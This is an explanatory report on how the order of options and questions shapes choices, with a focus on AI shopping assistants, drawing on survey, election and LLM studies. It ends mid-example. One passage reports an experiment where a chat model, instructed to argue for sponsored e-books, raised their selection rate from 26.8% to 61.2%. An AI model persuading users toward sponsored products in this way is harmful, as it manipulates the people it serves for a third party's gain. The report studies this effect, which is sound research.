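# Measuring response-order and question-order effects in conversational AI recommendations

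## What are order effects, and where do they enter a conversation with an AI assistant?

An order effect is a change in what people choose or answer that comes only from the order of the options or questions. Survey researchers have studied two forms of it for decades. A *response-order effect* occurs when an option's position alone changes how often people choose it. A *question-order effect* occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. Both matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because an assistant that helps someone choose a product sets the order of its questions and of the products it lists. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products.

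An invented conversation shows where order effects enter. A user asks an assistant about video-editing software, then about laptop battery life, and then for a laptop recommendation. The assistant asks for her budget, and she says $1,000. It asks how much weight she would carry, and she says no more than 1.5 kilograms. It then searches the web, reads about ten laptops that might suit her, and lists three, each with a sentence or two of reasons. She buys one of the three.

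Real products work much like this. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) includes a gaming laptop under $1,000 among its example requests. The tool asks about budget and desired features, draws on the user's past conversations if memory is on, searches the web, and then produces a buyer's guide to the top products.

Order enters the laptop conversation in four places: the assistant's questions, the user's earlier questions, the list of laptops the assistant reads, and the list the user sees.

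### The four entry points

The order of an assistant's questions can affect its recommendation when the user's answer to one question depends on whether they have already heard the other. Suppose the assistant asks a laptop buyer about budget and then weight. If the buyer would say under $1,000 and under 1.5 kilograms in either order, the same laptops qualify. But a buyer who is asked about weight first may think about carrying the laptop to work every day, and then name a higher budget.

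A theoretical paper gives a precise version of this. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, treat each question as a split of the remaining items into groups. The user does not yet know the individual items, so she picks the group whose items are worth most to her on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four laptops have these values to her:

| | Light | Heavy |
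|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 0 |
| Expensive | 7 | 5 |

If the assistant asks about price first, she compares an average of 5 for the cheap laptops with 6 for the expensive ones. She chooses "expensive", then "light", and ends with a laptop worth 7. If it asks about weight first, she compares 8.5 for light with 2.5 for heavy, chooses "light", then "cheap", and ends with the laptop worth 10. Her answer to the price question changes because the weight question came before it. The paper contains no experiment with people, so it doesn't show whether real users behave like this.

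Assistants also often ask their questions after listing some products. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping queries to consumer AI products. Among answers that already named a product or brand, 82% of ChatGPT's, 94% of Gemini's and 97% of Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) contained a clarifying question. A user who replies to such a question has already seen some products.

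**The user's own earlier questions** can affect both her and the assistant. She had asked about video editing and then about batteries, which can put battery life at the front of her mind when she compares laptops. The assistant reads those questions along with the new request, so they can also affect what it recommends. *CURATe* (2024), a benchmark of how well assistants respect what users have told them about themselves, includes an early measurement of the effect on models, with no human users. Six models gave worse recommendations when the user's critical constraint came in the middle of the conversation. Scores for Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA 3 70B fell by about 11%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell to zero. All of these models are long out of date, so the numbers are of historical interest only.

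**The candidate list.** The ten laptops that the assistant reads about before it writes are its candidate list. The user never sees this list, which can be much longer than the one she is shown. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT through its API, the interface for software developers, web search returned about 37 pages per answer on average and the answer cited about three. The candidates have to come in some order, because the assistant normally takes in its material as one long text. *Model position bias* is a tendency to favour options by their place in that text. It is a property of the software, so it can exist even if every user weighs the final three laptops with perfect care. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the choice of products also draws on what the model generated before it considered any new search results.

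**The list the user sees.** The user may favour one of the three laptops because of its position in the list. This is the closest match to the response-order effects studied in survey research.

Order effects in the candidate list and the displayed list can compound. If the search engine happens to return a laptop first, the model's position bias may move it to the top of the answer, where the reader's habits may favor it again. An experiment that shuffles only the three displayed laptops will miss the effect of the candidate list's order.

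### Primacy, recency, contrast and assimilation

Response-order effects can favour options that come early (*primacy*) or late (*recency*). With primacy, the same laptop sells better at the top of a written list than at the bottom. With recency, a listener picks the last laptop that a voice assistant named. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* associates primacy with self-completed questionnaires and recency with telephone interviews. One common explanation of primacy is *satisficing*, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. By analogy, one would expect primacy in a typed chat and recency in a spoken one, though the survey findings do not establish that.

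Question-order effects also come in two kinds. A *contrast* effect pushes the later answer away from the earlier one. In 2003, Pew asked Americans whether gay and lesbian couples should be able to enter legal agreements with the same rights as marriage. Support was 45% when people had just said whether they favoured same-sex marriage, and 37% when they had not. An *assimilation* effect pulls the later answer towards the earlier one. In a November 2008 Pew poll, 66% said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, compared with 81% when people had first answered whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans.

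An assistant's questions could produce either effect. A user who has just turned down a $2,000 laptop might think $1,200 is a modest price (contrast). A user who has just said she wants the best possible screen might then ask for the best of everything else (assimilation). These examples are hypothetical, unlike the percentages above, which come from surveys.

### A simple measure

The simplest way to put a number on a response-order effect is to take one option, A, and subtract:

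*order effect for A = share choosing A when A is first − share choosing A when A is later*

In a hypothetical example, 600 people see the same three laptops with the same descriptions. Laptop A comes first for 300 of them, and 120 (40%) choose it. It comes second or third for the other 300, and 90 (30%) choose it. The order effect for A is 40 − 30 = 10 percentage points, so coming first helped A. A negative result would mean that coming first hurt it.

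The measure is crude because it combines all the later positions. Suppose 36 of the 150 people who saw A second chose it (24%), as did 54 of the 150 who saw it third (36%). The total is still 90 of 300, and the order effect is still 10 points, but the last position is nearly as good as the first and only the middle is weak, so the list shows both primacy and recency. The result also applies only to laptop A. People will choose a laptop that almost everybody wants wherever it appears, so a researcher who wants a general figure has to average over many options.

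Pew Research Center (2019) averaged order effects across 21 surveys of its online panel between November 2015 and August 2018. The average was 3 percentage points for questions that asked people to tick everything that applied, and 0 for questions that made them answer each item separately. The way people have to respond can therefore matter as much as the order itself, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any survey figure to a chat.

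The subtraction shows that order caused the difference only if the order each user saw was chosen at random. If the assistant instead put A, a light machine, first for users who had asked for a light one, those users would have bought A more often wherever it appeared. With enough people, random assignment makes the group that sees A first and the group that sees it later alike in budget, taste and everything else, apart from small chance differences. A gap in purchases larger than chance would explain must then come from the order. Pew uses the same logic when it gives two versions of a questionnaire to random halves of a sample.

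Pew also shuffles the answer options in many of its questions. This spreads order effects evenly across the options, so no option gains an advantage in the overall results, but according to Pew's guide, it does not remove the effects. A shopper doesn't get this protection because she sees one list in one order and buys from it.

### How an assistant learns what to write

The program behind an AI assistant is a *language model*. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. Its training has two main phases. In pre-training, according to OpenAI, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent AI progress to post-training.

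*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for post-training. The model first learns to follow instructions by training on examples of good answers. Next, people compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Their judgments train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores answers. The gap between two scores usually represents the chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, with a gap of 0 meaning 50% and a gap of 1 meaning about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

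A reward model scores the answer as a whole, including the order of any list in it. Other measures ignore order. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model for shopping tasks, and it reports the model's accuracy as the percentage of products in an answer that meet the user's requirements. That percentage is the same regardless of the products' order.

### How a chat differs from a questionnaire

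Every respondent in a survey group gets the same questions and options in the same words, but an assistant generates new text each time. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers from the same system to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Sometimes the items were exactly the same and only the order had changed. The study tested only the systems and involved no users. To measure order effects, it is not enough to ask an assistant for a second answer with laptop A lower down, because the descriptions will probably change too, and the comparison then mixes order with wording.

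Unlike a survey, an assistant may also argue for the option it lists first, for example by explaining at length why the first laptop suits the user. Salvi and colleagues measured the effect of such arguments in an experiment where people picked an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. When a chat assistant placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with about 20% expected by chance. When the researchers also instructed the model to argue for those books, 61.2% did. An experiment that lets the assistant write a warmer description for whatever comes first would count most of that persuasion as an order effect.

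The first item may also be a deliberate best pick. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 79% of ChatGPT's product-naming answers stated a preference in the first person, as in "my pick", and 73% called some product the best. For Gemini, the figures were 7% and 43%. If the assistant lists the most suitable laptop first, a user who chooses it is following advice, and may be right to. A high share of purchases for first-listed products is therefore weak evidence of primacy, because good ranking would produce the same share even if position had no influence.

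Questions also affect more in a chat than in a poll. A pollster who asks about marriage and then about legal agreements doesn't reword the second question in response to the first answer, whereas an assistant that asks about budget uses the answer to decide which laptops to look for. Answering questions can also change how carefully the user checks what follows. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who first answered two clarifying questions spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement. The experiment compared asking with not asking, so it doesn't show whether asking about budget before weight leads to a different purchase than asking about weight first.

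## What have surveys and elections shown about the order of answer options?

Most of the evidence on response-order effects comes from *split-ballot experiments*, in which different groups of respondents get the same options in different orders. These respondents were talking to interviewers or filling in questionnaires, not using AI assistants.

A classic example comes from the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed a question that came with a printed card. The card listed 13 qualities a child might have, and respondents chose the three they found most desirable. For 905 people the card ran in its standard order, and for 446 it ran in reverse. These are five of the 13 results:

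| Quality | Place on standard card | Share choosing it | Place on reversed card | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Honesty | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Consideration for others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Being a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Six qualities were in the top three places on one card and the bottom three on the other. The share of respondents who chose them was on average 11.6 percentage points higher when they were near the top, which is a large primacy effect. Honesty was the most popular quality on both cards, but good manners fell from fifth most popular to eleventh.

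People were not assigned to the two cards purely at random, and those who saw the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argued that this flaw probably hid part of the effect, because better-educated people tend to put less weight on manners and more on consideration for others, the opposite of what the standard card produced.

Respondents then used the same card to pick the three *least* important qualities, and this time the order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this was because people had already been through the list once and had three fewer options to consider.

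By contrast, when options are read aloud, the last one tends to gain. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, such as whether unemployment or crime was the more important problem. About half the respondents, chosen at random, heard the options in one order, and the rest heard them in reverse. On average, an option gained 2.19 points from coming last. There was a statistically significant effect (larger than chance would easily explain) favoring the last option (recency) in 19.2% of the experiments and the first option (primacy) in only 1.8%.

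The remaining experiments, almost four in five, showed no significant effect, but this is only limited evidence that order had no effect. The average experiment had 853 respondents, or about 425 for each order. With groups of that size, a difference has to reach roughly 6 or 7 points to be significant, so most of the experiments could not have detected a 2-point effect on their own.

### The mode rule and its exceptions

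Both results fit the usual rule of primacy for options that people read and recency for options that they hear, sometimes called a mode effect after the mode of the interview. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because people could choose three of the 13 options on the card but only one of the two options in each telephone question. The gap between 11.6 and 2.19 points therefore doesn't show that readers are more easily swayed than listeners.

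When people both see and hear the options, seeing them appears to have the stronger influence on the order effect. Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, cite earlier research that found primacy in face-to-face interviews with cards, whether or not the interviewer also read the options aloud.

Rating scales are an exception. Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, report that answers on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" generally shift towards the start of the scale in both written and spoken surveys. The options form a continuum, so people can find their place without considering every point. The effects tend to be small. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found ten studies that reversed agreement scales.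 In nine of them, the average answer moved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread.

The wording of a spoken question also affects recency. In "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", the first sentence sounds like a complete question, so a listener may start forming an answer before hearing either option. Holbrook and colleagues found that recency was about 1.5 points weaker in questions like this than in questions worded to make people wait for the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

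### Three explanations

Krosnick and Alwin's explanation is **satisficing**, an idea they borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. People reading a list start at the top and tend to look for reasons to accept an option before reasons to reject it, so they quickly find points in favour of the first one. If it seems good enough, a person who wants to save effort can stop there. Those who read on have less attention for the later options because they are still thinking about the earlier ones.

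The same habits produce recency when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before, so only the last can be considered without interruption. Because listeners look for reasons to accept an option, this extra time to think favors the last one. If this account is right, order effects should be larger when questions are hard, when people are less able or less motivated to think them through, and when a long list contains several acceptable answers.

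**Limits of memory** are a simpler explanation for order effects in spoken lists. By the end of a long list, the last few options are still in short-term memory and the first few may have reached long-term memory, so people forget the middle ones most easily. But memory limits cannot explain primacy on a printed card, because the options stay in view. They are also unlikely to be the main cause of recency in the Gallup questions, since most people can remember two options.

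**The thoughts that each option provokes** are central to a third account, by Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. They were trying to make sense of a field full of apparently inconsistent findings. Their model agrees that people think most about early options when reading and about late options when listening. But extra thought only helps an option if the thoughts are favourable. If someone dislikes all the options, the one they think about most will suffer most. The model therefore makes four predictions:

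| | Mostly favourable thoughts | Mostly unfavourable thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Options seen | Primacy | Recency |
| Options heard | Recency | Primacy |

Suppose a shopper reads about three laptops that are all too heavy for her. She may study the first closely and notice every fault, skim the other two, and choose the third. Under the original satisficing account, we would expect primacy here too. In a later version, presented in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998), the last option can benefit when people can think only of reasons against each one. This brings the satisficing account and the model of Schwarz and colleagues closer together. The main remaining difference is that the satisficing account includes ability, motivation and difficulty as factors, which the model leaves out.

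Visual explanations of order effects all assume that people look more at the early options, which eye-tracking can test by recording where they look. In *Eye-Tracking Data*, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008) found that people answering a web survey spent more time looking at the first few options in a list than at those near the end. Kaminska and Foulsham report that, in the same study, about 10% of respondents never looked at the last two options in a list of 12, and 75 to 80% skipped at least one option on a typical question.

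People skipping the end of the list can explain only part of a large order effect. Suppose 30% of people would choose the last option after reading the whole list. If 10% of people never see that option, and their preferences match everyone else's, its share falls by 3 points. Any further drop must come from people who saw the option but gave it less thought.

Höhne and Lenzner ran a similar experiment with 84 people in Germany, using agreement scales. Order effects were small, and more likely on vertical scales than on horizontal ones. Participants did not read every category or look at all of them equally, which Höhne and Lenzner took as support for satisficing. But this fits the model of Schwarz and colleagues about as well, because under that model readers also concentrate on the early options. Eye movements show how long someone looked at an option but not whether they liked it. Comparing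 a list of attractive options with a list of unattractive ones could distinguish between the two explanations.

### What makes the effects larger or smaller

Order effects were larger among people with less education. In the telephone experiments, the average recency effect was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had, and 0.57 among those with at least some college. Krosnick and Alwin found a similar pattern on the printed card when they divided people by education and vocabulary test score. All six qualities at the ends of the list showed significant effects in the lower-scoring group, compared with one in the higher-scoring group, although a difference in sample size accounts for part of that contrast. Age made no difference in the telephone experiments, where the effect was about 2 points both above and below age 65.

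Holbrook and colleagues scored each question's difficulty by its number of sentences, sentence length and word length. Harder questions produced more recency among people without any college education, but made almost no difference among people with some. Options that were complete sentences also produced about 1.9 points more recency than single words. Difficulty does not fully explain order effects, since Höhne and Lenzner cite studies that found them in short, simple questions.

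The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In the Gallup data, each earlier question added about 0.03 points to the recency effect, so 50 more questions would add 1.5 points. But among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, the number of questions had no detectable influence.

Höhne and Lenzner cite 1990 work by George Bishop that found order effects to be largely unrelated to how involved people were with an issue. Researchers had proposed as early as 1942 that people with strong opinions would resist these effects, since they know their answer before they see the list. But people can be interested in an issue without having a settled choice, and elections offer better evidence about people who have one.

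### Ballot order

Elections show whether order still matters when the choice has real consequences. Many American jurisdictions rotate the order of candidates' names between areas, so researchers can compare how the same candidate did in different positions.

Miller and Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties in 1992, where officials rotated the order of candidates' names from one precinct to the next. The rotation was not strictly random, but the groups of precincts that received different orders had similar turnout and, in the one county with suitable census data, similar populations. Order had a significant effect in 57 of the races (48%), nearly always benefiting candidates listed first. In those 57 races, candidates received an average of 2.33 points more when listed first than when listed last. The average across all 118 races would be lower, because this figure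 excludes races with no significant effect.

The effects were larger in races that voters knew little about. They were about 1.3 points larger when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties, other things being equal, and they shrank as newspaper coverage increased. In the presidential race, Bill Clinton, George H. W. Bush and Ross Perot gained no detectable advantage from being listed first in any of the three counties. Unexpectedly, the effects were smaller for races further down the ballot, where tired voters should have been more likely to settle for the first name. Miller and Krosnick suggested that some of those voters might have started choosing at random instead.

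California provides a larger test. Since 1975, state officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet from a lottery container before each statewide election. The resulting random alphabet sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts. In each district after that, the name at the top moves to the bottom and the others move up one place. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this procedure to study 473 candidates in elections between 1978 and 2002. They compared each candidate's share of the vote in first place with the share in all other places, the same subtraction as the simple measure of an order effect for laptop A. The average gains from first place, in percentage points, were:

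| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Minor parties (range of party averages) | 0.16 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 6.59 |
| Candidates for a nonpartisan office | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, major-party candidates had no detectable gain from being listed first, though the margin of error allows for a gain of just under one point. In primaries, they gained about two points. Party labels help voters choose between candidates in a general election but not in a primary, where the candidates belong to the same party.

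Minor-party candidates in general elections gain few percentage points from being listed first because few people vote for them, but the gain can be very large relative to their support. In the 2000 presidential election, John Hagelin received about 0.1% of the vote in California and gained 0.06 percentage points from being listed first.

Ho and Imai explain these results with a model close to satisficing. In the model, voters read down the ballot and stop when considering another name no longer seems worth the effort. This implies that order effects grow with the number of candidates, and they roughly did.

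The study also shows how easily chance differences between districts can look like an order effect. An earlier analysis had found that George W. Bush did 9 points better in California in 2000 when listed first than when listed last. But a single lottery had set the order for the whole state. With seven candidates, each position covered only 11 or 12 districts, and the districts where Bush came first happened to have more registered Republicans. Voters had registered before the election, so the ballot order could not have caused that difference. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places, Bush's advantage fell to about 1 point and was no longer significant.

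The effect of name order on major-party candidates has been disputed. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, a later analysis of 402 candidates in 76 statewide California elections, reports a small effect whichever statistical method is used. There is less dispute about primaries. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) found that candidates did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary. In seven of those 71, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin of victory. A study of Texas primaries, described in Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results*, put the effect at one or two points in high-profile races and up to about ten in others.

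### How a chat reply compares

A typed recommendation resembles a show card or a ballot, where people tend to favor the options listed first (primacy). For spoken recommendations, studies of spoken product lists are a better guide than telephone polls about politics.

Choosing between unfamiliar products resembles voting in a nonpartisan race or a primary. If a user has never heard of any of the three laptops an assistant lists, she has little to go on besides their descriptions and their order. A brand she already trusts could work like a party label and reduce the effect of order. The ballot results suggest that order would matter least for products people know well and most for obscure ones, but the effect sizes from elections can't be assumed to apply to product recommendations.

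Other differences suggest smaller effects in a chat. An assistant might list three laptops rather than 13 qualities, and few people will skip the end of a list that short. A survey respondent loses nothing by settling for an acceptable answer, whereas someone spending $1,000 on a laptop has a reason to keep reading. The buyer can also reread the list or ask for a comparison. Order had almost no effect when Krosnick and Alwin's respondents used their card a second time, although they were then answering a different question. People choosing a film to watch tonight have much less reason to take such care.

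The most important difference may be that an assistant often chooses its first item deliberately, whereas California sets its ballot order by lottery, so the order carries no information about who would govern well. First place could therefore affect choices far more in a chat than on a ballot, even for a user who reads every option carefully.

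## What have surveys shown about the order of questions?

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report the share who said yes:

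| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Clinton scored 7 points higher when he came after Gore, and Gore scored 8 points lower when he came after Clinton. Comparing different groups of respondents, Gore led by 18 points when each man came first and by 3 points when each came second. Within each group, his lead was nearly the same. He led by 10 points (60 to 50) among people asked about Clinton first and by 11 points (68 to 57) among those asked about Gore first, so a pollster who used only one order would have seen no sign of the effect.

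This is assimilation, since each man's rating moved towards the other's when people rated him second. The usual explanation is that people saw the president and vice president as very similar, so their opinion of one carried over to the other.

The ratings were not stable. According to *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013), a Gallup poll in early October had Clinton ahead, 56% to 47%. The 18-point lead may therefore be a poor measure of what Americans thought of the two men that autumn. But the order effect doesn't depend on the ratings being stable, because Gallup interviewed both halves of the sample over the same two days.

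### Even-handedness

The best-known question-order effect is older and larger. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment. Both times, as Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's work recounts, far fewer people accepted Communist reporters when that question came first. Counts from the repeat, in Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, give these shares in favour:

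| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Let Communist reporters in | 57% | 76% |
| Let American reporters in | 83% | 66% |

(The column headings in Smith's table appear to be the wrong way round, so these figures follow his text.)

Schuman attributes the effect to a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it hard to refuse the same right to Communist ones. Likewise, someone who has just refused Communist reporters can be consistent only by refusing American ones too.

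If so, the effect should depend on the answer a person gave first, and Smith found that it did. Nearly everyone who would admit Communist reporters would also admit American ones, whatever the order. Among those who would refuse Communist reporters, 40% would admit American ones when the American question came first and 22% when it came second. These two groups aren't directly comparable, because order also changed who refused Communist reporters: 74 of 174 people refused them when the Communist question came first, and 40 of 170 when it came second.

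A survey about compulsory national service found a similar effect. 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured a year of service for young men when asked about them first, compared with 33.1% when asked about young women first. Most or all of the difference, depending on how Smith grouped the answers, came from people who opposed service for women.

### General questions after specific ones

Other pairs of questions ask about a whole and one of its parts. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, asked 360 undergraduates how often they dated and how satisfied they were with life. When the dating question came first, the answers had a correlation of 0.66. When the life satisfaction question came first, there was almost no correlation. Answering the dating question first had apparently brought dating to mind just before students judged their lives as a whole.

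Comparing the share of people who give an answer under each question order can miss an effect like this. If thinking about dating makes some students more satisfied with life and others less, the average may hardly change even though many individual answers do.

Later evidence that question order affects reported life satisfaction is weaker. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi in which earlier questions had only a small effect, with no consistent pattern across studies. Results are also inconsistent for questions about marriage and general happiness. Smith found that among people with very happy marriages, 56% called themselves very happy in general if the marriage question came first, and 48% if it came second. A similar experiment by Schuman and Presser had found the opposite effect.

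Asking a specific question first can also move answers to a general question further from answers to the specific one. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives an example about driving. When the general question came first, 34% said that driving standards had fallen, compared with 27% when it followed a question about younger drivers. The whole difference came from respondents aged 45 or over, among whom it was 12 points. One possible reason is *subtraction*, in which people who have just judged young drivers take the next question to be about everyone else.

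Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed the inclusion/exclusion model to explain both directions. To judge something, a person needs a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. If the person includes what the earlier question brought to mind in that picture, the result is assimilation. If the person leaves it out, or uses it as the standard, the result is contrast. For example, a student who counts a happy romance as part of "my life" reports a better life, while a driver who sets young drivers aside reports better driving.

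People tend to leave information out of a judgment when they suspect that it came to mind for an irrelevant reason, when it doesn't belong to the thing they are judging, or when using it would mean repeating themselves. Avoiding repetition is a norm of ordinary conversation, and Strack, Martin and Schwarz concluded that such norms determined whether their students used the dating information. If an interviewer introduces the two questions as a pair, respondents can take "your life as a whole" to mean "your life apart from dating".

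The model is harder to use for predicting results. Clinton and Gore belonged to the same administration, which would explain why people's views of them converged. But Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole both led Republicans in Congress in 1995, and people's views of them diverged when Gallup asked about their honesty.

Answers to a well-known pair of questions about abortion are also hard to explain by subtraction. The general question is about a married woman who wants no more children, and the specific one is about a likely birth defect. In Smith's counts, support on the general question was 61% when that question came first and 48% when it came second. Support fell from 19% to 6% even among people who rejected abortion for a birth defect, although subtraction should have changed only the answers of people who accepted that reason. That group had only 99 members, so the result is weak evidence by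 itself. Smith suggested that asking the specific question first changes what the general one means to everybody, by making clear that the general one involves no special circumstances.

### Four patterns

In a 2002 review, David Moore sorted question-order effects into four types. He compared each question's result when it came first with its result when it came second, and gave a Gallup poll as an example of each. Wang and Busemeyer reanalysed the polls using only people who gave one of the two main answers to both questions, which is why the Clinton and Gore figures here differ from the published ones:

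| Moore's type | Question | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| | Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| | Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% |
| | Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
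| | Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% |

Moore's consistency type is the same as assimilation, and the contrast type is contrast in the usual sense. The additive and subtractive types fit neither term well. Each racial question drew more "many" or "almost all" answers when asked second than either question drew when asked first, so the two results cannot simply have moved towards each other. A likely reason is that the first question makes racial hostility in general easier to think about.

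### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer proposed that a single rule holds beneath most of these patterns. Each question's own result may move when the order changes, but the share of people who give the *same* answer to both questions should not. For two yes-or-no questions, A and B:

*P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A)*

They called this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". The Clinton and Gore poll provides a simple check:

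| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| **Same answer to both** | **77.85%** | **77.55%** |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by almost the same amount. The sum of these two shares differed by only 0.3 points between the two question orders.

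One poll of this size can't establish the rule, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 5.5 points. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014), Wang, Solloway and colleagues therefore tested the rule on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it.

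More than half of the 72 datasets covered just two pairs of topics. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) lists 26 that paired approval of the president with satisfaction with the country, and 15 that paired approval of the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The equality holds automatically wherever question order has no effect, so a survey tests it properly only if the order changed the answers.

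An earlier question can change how people answer a later one. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the country when they had just been asked about George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% without that earlier question.

The Rose and Jackson poll clearly violates the equality. About 66% of people gave the same answer to both questions when Rose came first, and 81% when Jackson did. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality should fail here because the interviewer explained each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The derivation assumes that nothing except the previous answer changes a person's state of mind between the questions. An AI assistant usually supplies information between its questions, so there is no strong reason to expect the equality to hold for its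 users.

### Why "quantum"?

The rule came from a model that applies the mathematics of quantum theory to opinions. In that mathematics, the order of the questions can affect the answers. A model based on ordinary probability has to add order effects separately, because "yes to A and yes to B" is the same event as "yes to B and yes to A".

The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. The chance of a yes is the square of the length of the arrow's shadow on the yes axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer, and the model uses that new position for the next question.

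In Wang and Busemeyer's simplified example, the arrow's shadow is 0.837 on Clinton's yes axis and 0.979 on Gore's. Squaring these gives a 70% chance of a yes for Clinton and 96% for Gore when that question comes first. The two sets of axes are 45 degrees apart, so after any answer to one question, the chance of a yes to the other is 50%. The gap between Clinton and Gore therefore disappears when each is asked about second. It nearly disappeared in the real poll too, although in the example both ratings fall. The full model allows more dimensions and can fit the data better.

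The equality follows from a few lines of algebra. Let A and B stand for projecting the arrow onto the yes answers, and I for leaving it unchanged. When A comes first, the chance of two matching answers depends on

*ABA + (I − A)(I − B)(I − A)*

Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A, and the expression simplifies to

*I − A − B + AB + BA*

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the chance of matching answers must be equal in both orders, wherever the arrow and the axes lie. The prediction is unusual in psychology because it has no parameters that researchers can adjust to fit the data.

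### Objections to the quantum reading

The equality does not require a quantum explanation. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, a paper that applies the test to language models, proves that a simple habit of repetition also satisfies it. Suppose that 40% of the time, people repeat their first answer when they reach the second question, and otherwise answer as if it had come first. Using the published Clinton and Gore figures:

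- Clinton in second place: 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 50% = 57.2%
- Gore in second place: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68% = 60.8%

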